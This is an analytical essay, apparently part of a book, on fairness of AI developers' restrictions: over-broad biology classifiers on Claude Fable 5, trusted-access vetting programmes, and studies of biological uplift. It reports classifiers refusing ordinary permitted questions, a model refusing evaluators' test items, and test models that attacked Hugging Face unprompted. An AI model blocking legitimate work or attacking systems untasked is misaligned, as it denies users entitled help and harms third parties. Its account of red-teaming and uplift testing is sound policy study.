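One could argue that OpenAI should openly move these harms into its framework. According to heise, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania. If that share held among the more than 900 million weekly users OpenAI counted in February 2026, it would be about 630,000 people. If chatbots gravely injured only one in 200 of them, that would be 3,150 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI can already measure how its models respond to such users. A critic could also call the risk "net new" because, although delusions are very old, nobody in 2021 could offer hundreds of millions of people a companion that was always available and inclined to agree with them.

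The estimate shows only how many people have symptoms. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and a chatbot may help some of them find treatment. I made up the one in 200 figure, and nobody has a reliable one. Still, there are so many users that a small effect could do a great deal of harm, and OpenAI can't dismiss the argument just because each injury happens separately.

A capability threshold is the wrong tool for preventing harm to vulnerable users, because that harm depends much more on how the developer has trained the model to behave than on how capable it is. A threshold for biological weapons is useful because a more capable model is more dangerous in the wrong hands. But when OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to signs of psychosis and mania, it did not have to make the model less capable. The framework's main safeguards would also do little good, since protecting the weights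 from theft does not help a lonely user, and neither does vetting people for malicious intent. Capability still has some relevance, since a more capable model may be more engaging company, but developers should test every release for these harms, whatever the model's capability level.

The critic is right that testing alone does not oblige a company to hold back a model that does badly. OpenAI could address this by publishing a minimum standard for conversations with people in distress and promising not to release a model that falls below it. It would not need to call the problem a frontier risk, and informed adults could still see which restrictions were meant to protect them from themselves and object to them for that reason.

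## Is it fair to restrict everyone because a few would cause harm?

The virology student's complaint is that she endangers nobody, but the developer restricts her because somebody else might cause harm. An informed adult can also object to a rule that exists to protect her from herself, but that objection doesn't apply to the biological thresholds, because they protect other people.

The objection here is that the restriction is *overbroad*, meaning that it burdens many people who pose none of the danger that justifies it. Overbreadth is different from paternalism, which is interfering with people for their own good, but people easily confuse the two because either can leave them feeling insulted. A city that keeps everyone indoors at night to stop a few burglars is being overbroad but not paternalistic. A doctor who hides a diagnosis from one patient to spare him worry is being paternalistic,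 but she burdens nobody else. A developer can therefore have an excellent reason for a restriction, that it protects third parties, and still treat most of the people it restricts unfairly.

### Biology on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it set the safety classifiers to catch almost every question about biology and pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On earlier models, Anthropic had mostly blocked material that might help novices recreate known weapons.

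Scientists complained within a day. Claburn (2026) reports in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, was switched to the weaker model at the start of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz found that the word "cancer" alone triggered the switch. So did the question "What is protein?" when Understanding AI tried it, though Fable 5 was answering it normally by the time the article came out. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, in a post quoted by Reece (2026), called it "deeply wrong" that the filters often blocked even medical questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

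Only some of these complaints are about the policy. A classifier that blocks "hello!" has presumably malfunctioned, and better engineering would fix it without anyone having to decide how much biology is safe. But "What is protein?" is a biology question, and Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions.

Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers everyone who uses the model, including people writing software and emails. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier stopped every one, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

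Anthropic explained its caution in the system card. It was already treating the underlying model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but found this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it introduced the broad block in response. The block therefore went further than any threshold determination required, and the people it affected could not have predicted it from the thresholds alone.

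*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the block was so broad because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic expected the block to frustrate legitimate users and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

### What changed in August

Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 in June and that the model was back by July 1. The biology block lasted until August 6. By then Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should allow, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related redirections fell by about 85% across its products.

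People can now usually get answers about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and doctors can get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still redirects a large fraction of requests in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later version, still warns that the safeguards automatically send many biology queries to less capable models.

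The effect of a block depends on the product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the weaker model answers automatically in the company's apps, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who connect to the model directly get no answer unless they have set up a substitute. The August revision reached Anthropic's own apps and platform first, and customers who use the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait.

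The 85% figure measures the drop in all redirected requests, so it does not show how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. For example, if the old classifier redirected 990 harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones, the new one would redirect 150 in total. Those 150 could include all 10 dangerous requests or none of them. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate.

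The figure also doesn't show how many innocent people the classifier still stops, partly because Anthropic uses "false positive" in a narrower sense than the student would. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier stops something outside the topics it is supposed to cover, and virology is one of those topics. If the student asks Fable 5 why her two measurements disagree and gets Opus 5 instead, the classifier has worked as intended, even though her question is harmless. Anthropic could therefore eliminate every false positive, as it defines them, and still stop nearly every honest virologist.

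### Why nearly everyone blocked is innocent

Even a very accurate classifier stops mostly harmless people when dangerous people are rare. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology in a year, and ten of them want to make a weapon. The classifier flags 99% of the dangerous people and only 1% of the others. That comes to about ten dangerous people and 10,000 harmless ones, so only one in a thousand of the people it flags is dangerous. In general, the dangerous share of the people flagged is

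s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of users who are dangerous (the base rate), s is the share of dangerous users the classifier flags, and f is the share of harmless users it flags. Here b is one in 100,000. Before even half of the people flagged were dangerous, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000 too, which is a thousand times better than the classifier in the example.

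A broader classifier might flag half of the harmless users, or 500,000 people. Reducing that number by 85% would spare 425,000 of them, but more than 99.98% of the people still flagged would be harmless.

The classifier also affects some harmless people much more than others. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless *requests*, and its mistakes are independent, someone who asks one question a year will probably never be wrongly flagged. A biologist who asks 100 a year has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag that year.

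All these numbers are invented, and the real base rate is unknown. The pattern holds for any search for something very rare. In airport security, for example, nearly every passenger searched is innocent, yet few people want to stop the searches. So a restriction is not unfair just because nearly everyone it blocks is innocent. Its fairness also depends on how much each person loses and how much harm it prevents.

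### The case for restricting everyone anyway

The reasoning behind a broad block combines four claims:

- With the model's help, a few users would do grave harm to other people.
- The developer cannot tell in advance who they are.
- A narrower restriction would let them through.
- The burden on everyone else is small enough to be worth it.

A sceptic can point out that there may be nobody who would cause grave harm. The most detailed public evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of worrying biological research with Claude, none involving Fable 5. In one case, a user wanted help with a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. But all five cases involved working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

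Nobody should wait for the first pandemic before trying to prevent one, so a small probability of a very large harm can be enough to justify restricting everyone. But a developer who makes this argument is making a claim about probability, and can't support it just by describing how terrible an attack would be. How strong the evidence has to be is a separate question.

### Can the developer tell who is dangerous?

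Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody like a comic-book villain, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Some people may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If a developer had asked those researchers about their intentions, they could have honestly described harmless ones, and their work would have been just as dangerous.

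Yet Anthropic did pick out its five cases from an enormous number of conversations. The users had hidden their locations, and one had told Claude to keep the description of his toxins vague in progress reports. The student does neither. If such signs separate suspicious users from ordinary ones, the developer could restrict the suspicious users without restricting the student.

This objection is partly right. The signs emerged from investigations, one of which covered thousands of messages over several weeks, whereas a classifier has to decide about a request immediately. Even after investigating, Anthropic was unsure of the scientists' aims, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that this was partly why it withheld their names. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found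 about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

A developer usually can't identify a dangerous person from one request, but it can learn something from a person's identity and history. That is a reason to vet scientists and give them more access rather than treat everyone alike.

### Would a narrower restriction have failed?

In August, two months after launch, Anthropic allowed most of what it had been blocking and said that the new classifier still generally caught the dangerous material. This suggests that a broad block was not the only safe option.

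Anthropic can answer that the narrower classifier did not exist in June, so it had to choose between releasing Fable 5 with a broad block and withholding the model from everyone until the new classifier was ready. Biologists would have gone without its help in biology either way, but the broad block let everyone else use the model. This is a good defence because it is hard to object to a rule that leaves one group no worse off than the alternative and makes many other people better off.

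But the defence applies only to a temporary block. It gets weaker every month, and it can't justify restrictions that Anthropic keeps for other reasons. It also depends on the assumption that the model had to come out in June, though Anthropic had a commercial interest in releasing it early.

Anthropic has a better argument for the restrictions that remain. Two of its five cases involved researchers studying venoms and toxins. Its older, narrower classifier largely let both researchers continue, as intended, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. Their work could have led to new painkillers or new poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such technical fields, because it can't reliably detect the user's intent. It also concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities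 is through programmes for trusted users.

If that is right, narrowing the classifier would fail. But the same argument implies that a broad classifier will block people doing valuable work, however well Anthropic builds it. The argument supports a broad block for the public only if honest scientists can get access another way.

### How heavy is the burden?

A redirected user still gets an answer from Opus 5, a very capable model, so she loses almost nothing on a question about protein.

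To compare this burden with the harm, suppose the broad classifier from the example takes one hour a year from each of the 500,000 harmless people it flags. Suppose also that each of the ten dangerous people would have a one in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people, but only with this model's help. Stopping all ten would save an average of ten lives a year, and harmless people would lose 50,000 hours, or about six years, for each life saved. That is well worth it, since the typical victim would lose decades. If the chance were one in ten million, the restriction would save an average of one life a century, and harmless people would lose about 5,700 years for that life, which is far too much. Both chances are very small, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

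The calculation also leaves out what the harmless people would have done with the model. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to benefit the world is in biology and medicine. If Anthropic is right, a block that delays a new drug could also lead to deaths, and the comparison should include them.

Redirecting dangerous requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5 protects the public only if Fable 5 is considerably better at biology. But if it is, honest biologists lose a lot when they get Opus 5 instead. Anthropic could avoid this problem if weapon-makers needed different abilities from other scientists, but it says in its own account of dual-use research that they often need the same ones.

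The August revision reduced the total burden, which in June had fallen on nearly everyone with a biology question. What remains falls mainly on virologists, toxicologists and drug designers, for whom the difference between the models is likely to matter most. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model also refused some test questions from several independent organisations, or passed them to Opus 4.8, so they could not fully evaluate it. This indirectly burdens everyone who relies on outsiders to check developers' claims about their models.

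### Paying for what other people might do

Even if all four claims are true, the student can ask why she should be restricted because of somebody else's crime. Criminal lawyers have discussed a similar problem with *remote harms*, which are acts that are harmless in themselves but lead to harm through another person's later choice. In *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, Dennis Baker gives the example of a beggar whom the police remove because criminals supposedly take begging as a sign that nobody is watching the neighbourhood. Baker objects to making the beggar a criminal for what other people might decide to do.

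Andreas von Hirsch, in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), treats this as a question of fair imputation, which concerns when it is fair to hold one person answerable for another's free choice. Roughly, he thinks it is fair only if the first person has involved himself in that choice, for example by encouraging it. The student's connection with a weapon-maker is even weaker than the beggar's with a burglar. The weapon-maker never sees her question, so it can't encourage him, and he will ask his own whether or not she gets an answer.

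Restricting the student may still be permissible. Duff and Marshall (2014), in *'Remote Harms' and the Two Harm Principles*, point out that appeals to "the harm principle" usually conflate two principles. The first gives a reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes or risks harm to others, which is no reason to stop the student. The second gives a reason to criminalise conduct whenever doing so would efficiently prevent harm, which may well be a reason to stop her. Duff and Marshall (2015) decline to choose between the two. If preventing harm can be a reason by itself, the student's innocence does not settle whether she may be restricted, but it does affect what others may do to her.

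Douglas Husak's *Overcriminalization* (2008) sets limits on laws against creating risks. Among other things, the risk must be substantial, the law must reduce it, and the offender must be to some degree culpable. A law that made the student a criminal for asking about her measurements would fail the last test. But redirecting her question doesn't convict her of a crime or blame her for anything.

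The developer's own conduct matters more here. If Anthropic answered every question knowing that some answers would go to weapon-makers, it would itself be helping them, and it might well be answerable under a test like von Hirsch's. Its refusal is therefore partly a decision not to take part in someone else's crime. That is a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't justify penalising the people it refuses.

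Anthropic doesn't fully observe that distinction in its billing. According to Anthropic, customers who pay by usage are charged for a biology request even if the classifier blocks it before the model writes anything. The weaker model's answer costs extra, though Anthropic gives a credit for part of the cost of switching. The company charges for blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says that biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. But if the base-rate example is roughly right, most of the people paying are not attackers. The sums may be tiny, but Anthropic is charging innocent users to deter attackers, and it could avoid much of the unfairness by refunding users whose accounts show no sign of involvement in an attack.

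### The comparison with guns

Gun control raises the same problem. Most gun owners never shoot anyone, but a ban takes guns from all of them because of the few who would. Michael Huemer, in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003), argues that people have a right to own guns, partly for self-defence, and that a ban would be justified only if its benefits were many times greater than its harms. Hugh LaFollette, in *Gun Control* (2000), gives more weight to the inherent danger of guns, which are designed to cause harm.

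The comparison with guns helps the student in one respect, because biological knowledge is not designed to cause harm and much of it is for preventing disease. LaFollette's reason for controlling guns therefore applies less to the student than to a gun owner. But the comparison also helps the developer, because a murderer with a handgun usually kills a few people and a pathogen could kill millions, so a society can reasonably accept more burden on harmless people for each dangerous person it stops.

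The evidence is also very different. Researchers can count shootings and compare places with different laws, even if they argue about the results. There is no comparable record of pandemics started with a chatbot's help, so a developer has to estimate the danger from tests and threat models. Gun laws also allow options between a total ban and unrestricted sale, such as licences and background checks. These burden harmless people too, but most of them eventually get the gun they applied for.

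### Does a private company owe anyone a reason?

A much simpler defence of Anthropic is that a private company may decline to sell almost anything without explaining why, just as a brewery may stop making stout. The student has no right to Fable 5, and she could hardly say that Anthropic had treated her unfairly if it had never released the model.

This shows that she may have no claim to the answer, but she may still have a claim to a reason. Sanfilippo thinks that Anthropic owes something in return because it built its models on other people's open research. But those researchers published their work for everyone without asking for anything back, and if Anthropic does owe the public something, it owes the possible victims of an attack as well as biologists.

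A better argument is that only a few companies can make the most capable AI models, so users can't switch as easily as a brewery's customers can when it stops making stout. One of Claburn's interviewees predicted that people would not accept companies that centralise control over access to information. He has an interest in saying so, because he runs a service that helps remove models' safeguards, but the worry is reasonable. It was weaker in the summer of 2026 than it might become, because users had more permissive alternatives to Fable 5, whose filters Understanding AI judged almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

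Those alternatives make the restriction easier to bear but also less useful, because a weapon-maker can use them too. If every leading developer blocked the same questions, the restriction would stop more attackers, but harmless users would have nowhere else to go. A restriction therefore needs more justification when it is most likely to work, and a company can't avoid justifying it by saying that its customers are free to leave.

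A laboratory that has organised its work around a model also loses more from a new restriction than one that never had access, and should at least get notice and time to adapt. This was not a concern on the day Fable 5 came out, because nobody relied on it yet, and Anthropic now warns professional biologists not to rely on it.

Anthropic has also said publicly that unrestricted biology answers could contribute to a catastrophe, and it asks governments and the public to trust its judgement about such dangers. So it can't fairly tell anyone who doubts the evidence that its reasons are a private matter.

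Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid considered who should make such decisions in their 2007 article on the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences. They compared options from complete freedom for individual scientists to complete government control, rejected both extremes, and preferred that research institutions and the government share control or that an independent authority decide. A company that supplies a research tool was not one of their main candidates, yet Anthropic now voluntarily decides which biological questions its best public model will answer. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects to the lack of legal guardrails on its choices. Without them, there is little to protect the public if a developer blocks too little, or the student if it blocks too much.

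For now, she can see that the model has switched and press a button to report a mistake. Anthropic uses these reports to improve the classifier, but its help page describes no appeal that would let Fable 5 answer her question. For that, she has to apply for vetting.

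## What does vetting for access judge?

The virology student's best chance of getting an answer from the most capable models is trusted access for vetted users. Many countries treat explosives this way, letting quarries buy them under licence while barring the general public. Vetting addresses much of the complaint about overbreadth, because an honest biologist is no longer bound by rules designed for users the developer knows nothing about. But the developer now judges the person as well as the request, so it matters which of her qualities it is judging.

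### The programmes at the end of 2026

The cybersecurity programmes are further along than the biological ones. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. In October it began moving Glasswing's members into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which is open to applications.

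OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak Access. Since August it has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks on the user's own systems or those of a consenting owner.

These tiers determined each user's level of access when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, just after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to give paying users the general version, with standard safeguards, within days. It planned to open advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first and then to Daybreak Blue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. By late November, OpenAI had reduced Astra's refusals for Daybreak Red but was still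 working to reduce them for Blue.

In biology, Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The programme gives professionals a Mythos model with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants by September, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, but by late November life scientists could apply. OpenAI has a programme for biology on its main models and a separate route to GPT-Rosalind, which it reserves for frontier life-sciences research.

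| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of suspected flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, development of attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
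| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists | Professional biology research with Mythos models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, fewer refusals on Astra, specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Approved biology research on the main models |

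Approval does not remove every safeguard. Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data in every cyber tier. It also leaves its biology classifiers on for people it has approved for cyber work, which suggests that it is assessing risk in one field rather than a person's general character.

### What applicants have to show

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID, a description of the work and perhaps a live selfie. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires much more at the Red Team tier. A testing firm must show outside recognition, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a software flaw. A smaller firm without such recognition can show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with certificates in offensive security, and has a recent test report, contract or client reference. A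 company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Past conduct gets less attention than one might expect. For its higher tiers, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that background checks are in place, so the employer does most of the checking.

OpenAI vets institutions that want access for biology research. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also mention misconduct policies, controls against insider threats, and a named person who monitors how staff use the programme. OpenAI wants to distinguish "credible, well-governed" users from people with no legitimate scientific need.

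Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, and its cyber programme normally requires that people can review what automated systems flag. This can be difficult for a company with a secret drug candidate, and Anthropic is building a system that would keep the data in the customer's cloud storage. OpenAI's biology customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

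OpenAI's customers also take on financial risk. If a customer's use of the programme breaks its terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover what OpenAI has to pay. In the cyber programme, OpenAI also removes the usual limits on the customer's liability. Making the people who create a risk pay for the damage is a reasonable way to protect everyone else, but it favours applicants with good lawyers and insurance.

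### Danger or standing?

A check on applicants makes the admitted group safer only if dangerous people fail it more often than harmless people do. In terms of odds,

odds that an admitted person is dangerous = odds before the check × (share of dangerous applicants who pass ÷ share of harmless applicants who pass)

In the earlier invented example, ten people in a million are dangerous. If all million apply, and 20% of the dangerous and 80% of the harmless pass, the dangerous share falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 400,000. If half of each group passes, the share stays the same, as it would if the developer chose applicants at random. Five dangerous people and about half a million harmless ones lose access.

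Several of the requirements clearly relate to preventing harm to others. Advance approval from a system's owner means the test wrongs nobody. Security keys make it harder for a thief to use an applicant's account, though they reveal nothing about her character. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name.

The certificates and conference talks are more ambiguous because they measure skill. Skill can protect third parties, since a clumsy tester could crash a hospital's computers, but it also makes an attacker more dangerous. These credentials are therefore useful mainly as evidence that the applicant does this work for a living, assuming that few criminals spend years building a public career in security.

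That assumption is weaker in biology. Anthropic's five worrying cases all involved working scientists. The FBI concluded that a researcher at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He would have found it far easier than the student to prove a scientific need.

OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which measures usefulness rather than danger or skill. A decent argument for this is that OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse, so each person it admits adds a little risk. It can fairly ask what the public gets in return, just as a quarry has to explain why it wants explosives. The argument works for tools that can break into a power grid, but it is much weaker for a question about two measurements that disagree. When the risk is tiny, a harmless person shouldn't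 have to prove that she is useful to get an answer.

Vetting is therefore only partly based on preventing harm to others. That reason supports the security and authorisation rules well, but it supports the institutional requirements less well because they can exclude a careful person merely for lacking a respectable employer. OpenAI's minimum age of 18 for individual cyber access comes closest to testing maturity, though the company may simply want adults who can sign a contract.

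### Ratings that nobody applied for

OpenAI also judges people who never asked for special access. For example, Astra applies stricter refusals to accounts rated as higher risk. OpenAI's monitoring uses more context for those users, to catch abuse it would otherwise miss.

In principle this is fairer than a broad block, because it burdens only people who have given some sign of danger. It also looks at behaviour, which is better evidence of the risk to others than a certificate is. How fair it is in practice depends largely on which signs OpenAI uses, and its announcement of the measure does not explain them. A rating based on repeated attempts to get round a safeguard would be easy to defend, but one based on a user's country would penalise users for other people's conduct.

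The rarity of dangerous users is a problem here too. Suppose ten people in a million are dangerous, and the rating catches nine of them but also flags one in a thousand of the others. More than 99% of the accounts rated higher risk would still belong to harmless people. A user might notice only that Astra is more helpful to her colleague, and she can't contest a rating she doesn't know about. OpenAI has not explained in that announcement whether it tells users about their rating or how long a rating lasts.

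### Withholding freedom until people are ready

In *On Liberty*, Mill excluded children and whole peoples from his principle of liberty, and argued that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" as long as it aimed at their improvement. He had worked for decades at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Colonial governments went on arguing that self-rule had to wait until a people was ready, and they reserved that decision for themselves. The UN General Assembly rejected this reasoning in Resolution 1514 of December 1960, which declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

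Vetting resembles colonial rule in that the stronger party sets and marks the test, and may also have an interest in the result. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. But access to a company's service is not self-government, so having to use Opus 5 does not amount to being colonised. A newly independent country that governed itself badly would also suffer most of the harm itself, whereas a biological attack would harm strangers. So the resolution gives no reason to object to a test of whether someone is likely to hurt others. It is better used as a warning against tests of preparedness that have little to do with that danger, because the people who set them can always find someone unprepared.

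### Who is left out

Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest cyber tier at either company. Some individuals have access to Daybreak Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for it as an individual. OpenAI's biology programme has no individual route. Its approved uses include supervised scientific education, so the student might qualify if her university applied, but she can't make the university apply.

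Small laboratories can apply but may struggle to meet the conditions. A university can appoint someone to watch for insider threats and spread the cost over hundreds of research groups. In a laboratory of four people, one of the four would probably have to do that job alongside their other work.

Nationality matters as well. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, while working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. The US government also takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists a country's legal environment among the factors, along with the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Such compulsion is a real danger to third parties, because a state could force an honest laboratory to help it. But even a careful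 laboratory can do nothing about its country's laws.

Some applicants may fail for more mundane reasons. In the OpenAI forum thread *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, an applicant in Saudi Arabia, a country OpenAI supports, describes about ten failed attempts to verify their identity with an ID card and passport. We can't tell from one complaint whether the cause was policy or faulty software.

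Exclusion also costs businesses money. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms, which used to compete on talent and data, now also compete on access to models. The large security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners. A small rival had to work without Mythos Preview while customers compared its results with theirs.

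The harm can reach the public too. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. According to Forlini, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although the Red Team reviews are running late. Even two days is too long for a company that applies in the middle of an attack, so vetting protects defenders only if they apply beforehand.

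### Is there an appeal or an end date?

Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and keep any lower tier they have qualified for. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals for cyber verification, and its support staff could not overrule or explain a result.

One security researcher describes the effect in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another post on OpenAI's forum. Anthropic had approved the researcher immediately. The researcher also passed OpenAI's identity check, but the application still failed, and support could not escalate the case. The researcher suspected a bug, which is possible because OpenAI has admitted to a fault in its verification process. After correcting the fault, OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from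 the affected individual accounts, apologised, and invited some of the account holders to reapply, without promising to restore their access.

Developers have a fair reason to keep some details secret, because fully explaining each refusal would teach attackers what to hide. But a second reviewer could read the file and correct a mistake without telling the applicant how the detection works. Reapplying is a poor substitute for this review if the same process will repeat the mistake.

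Neither company has set an end date for these restrictions, but both have changed them as their safeguards changed. Anthropic, for example, stopped Fable 5 from finding software flaws for the general public but allows Fable 5.1 to do so, while still redirecting requests to exploit them. Anthropic made this change because it had become better able to separate defensive work from attacks, and it did not require users to be more mature. That fits a concern for third parties.

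A developer with that concern could also say in advance what conditions would lead it to drop the vetting. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, which ends once attackers have comparable tools. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from government and business might eventually be the best place to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also decide when the head start had ended and hear from people who were never given early access.

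## What have studies of biological uplift found?

Anthropic and OpenAI vet biologists because they think their best models might help someone make a biological weapon. Since nobody can test this on real would-be attackers, researchers use four substitutes. A written test that the model takes alone is the furthest from a real attack. The other three are closer: sessions in which experts play the attacker, trials in which people do written work with or without a model, and trials in which they do harmless work in a real laboratory. Models have looked most dangerous in the written tests and least dangerous in the laboratory.

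### Tests that the model takes alone

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It covers practical problems in virology experiments, much like the student's question about her two measurements. Each question has a list of statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities without AI got about 22% right. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was doing better than 94% of them, according to METR (2026).

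Scores rose further and then levelled off. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, and in September it reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Models may have stopped improving much at this kind of question, or the questions they still miss may be ambiguous or wrongly marked. Either way, every recent model easily beats the experts, so the test no longer helps a developer show that a new model is safe.

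Other tests are more like research. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, set a problem in which the test-taker predicts how well unfamiliar RNA sequences will perform and then designs better ones. The company has given it to 57 leading people in the field since 2018. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had scored above the 90th percentile of this group at prediction, and that one of its eight design attempts had beaten the best human design.

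These tests measure what a model can do on its own with questions written by someone who understands the subject. A beginner using the model might not know what to ask, or might not notice that the answer is wrong.

### Experts who play the attacker

In a red-teaming exercise for Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts in fields such as virology, immunology and biosecurity to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help, and then to rate how much it had helped. A 0 meant the model was no more useful than textbooks and a simple web search. A 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that few experts anywhere could have given the same advice. The median rating was 2. Two of the biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

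Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 as well. Two of its three chemistry raters thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. Such disagreement may reflect differences between the raters as much as the model's ability.

The experts who tested Mythos Preview liked how quickly it could summarise weeks of reading. They disliked that it tended to propose elaborate designs when simpler ones were more likely to work. It also stated guesses as confidently as established facts. Several experts found it most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to spot mistakes outside their own field.

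Red-teaming has no comparison group. An expert who produces a workable plan with the model might have produced one without it, and Anthropic accepts that experts can already do so. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on ratings of uplift, which are educated opinions about what would have happened without the model.

### Novices who answer questions with AI

A controlled trial measures uplift instead of relying on that opinion, because some participants work without the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices who could use several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one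 longer task each, either with AI or without it.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an *odds ratio*, which means AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by that amount. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2.63 to 6.87. It excludes 1, which would mean no effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

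On the VCT, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot is as good as a virologist.

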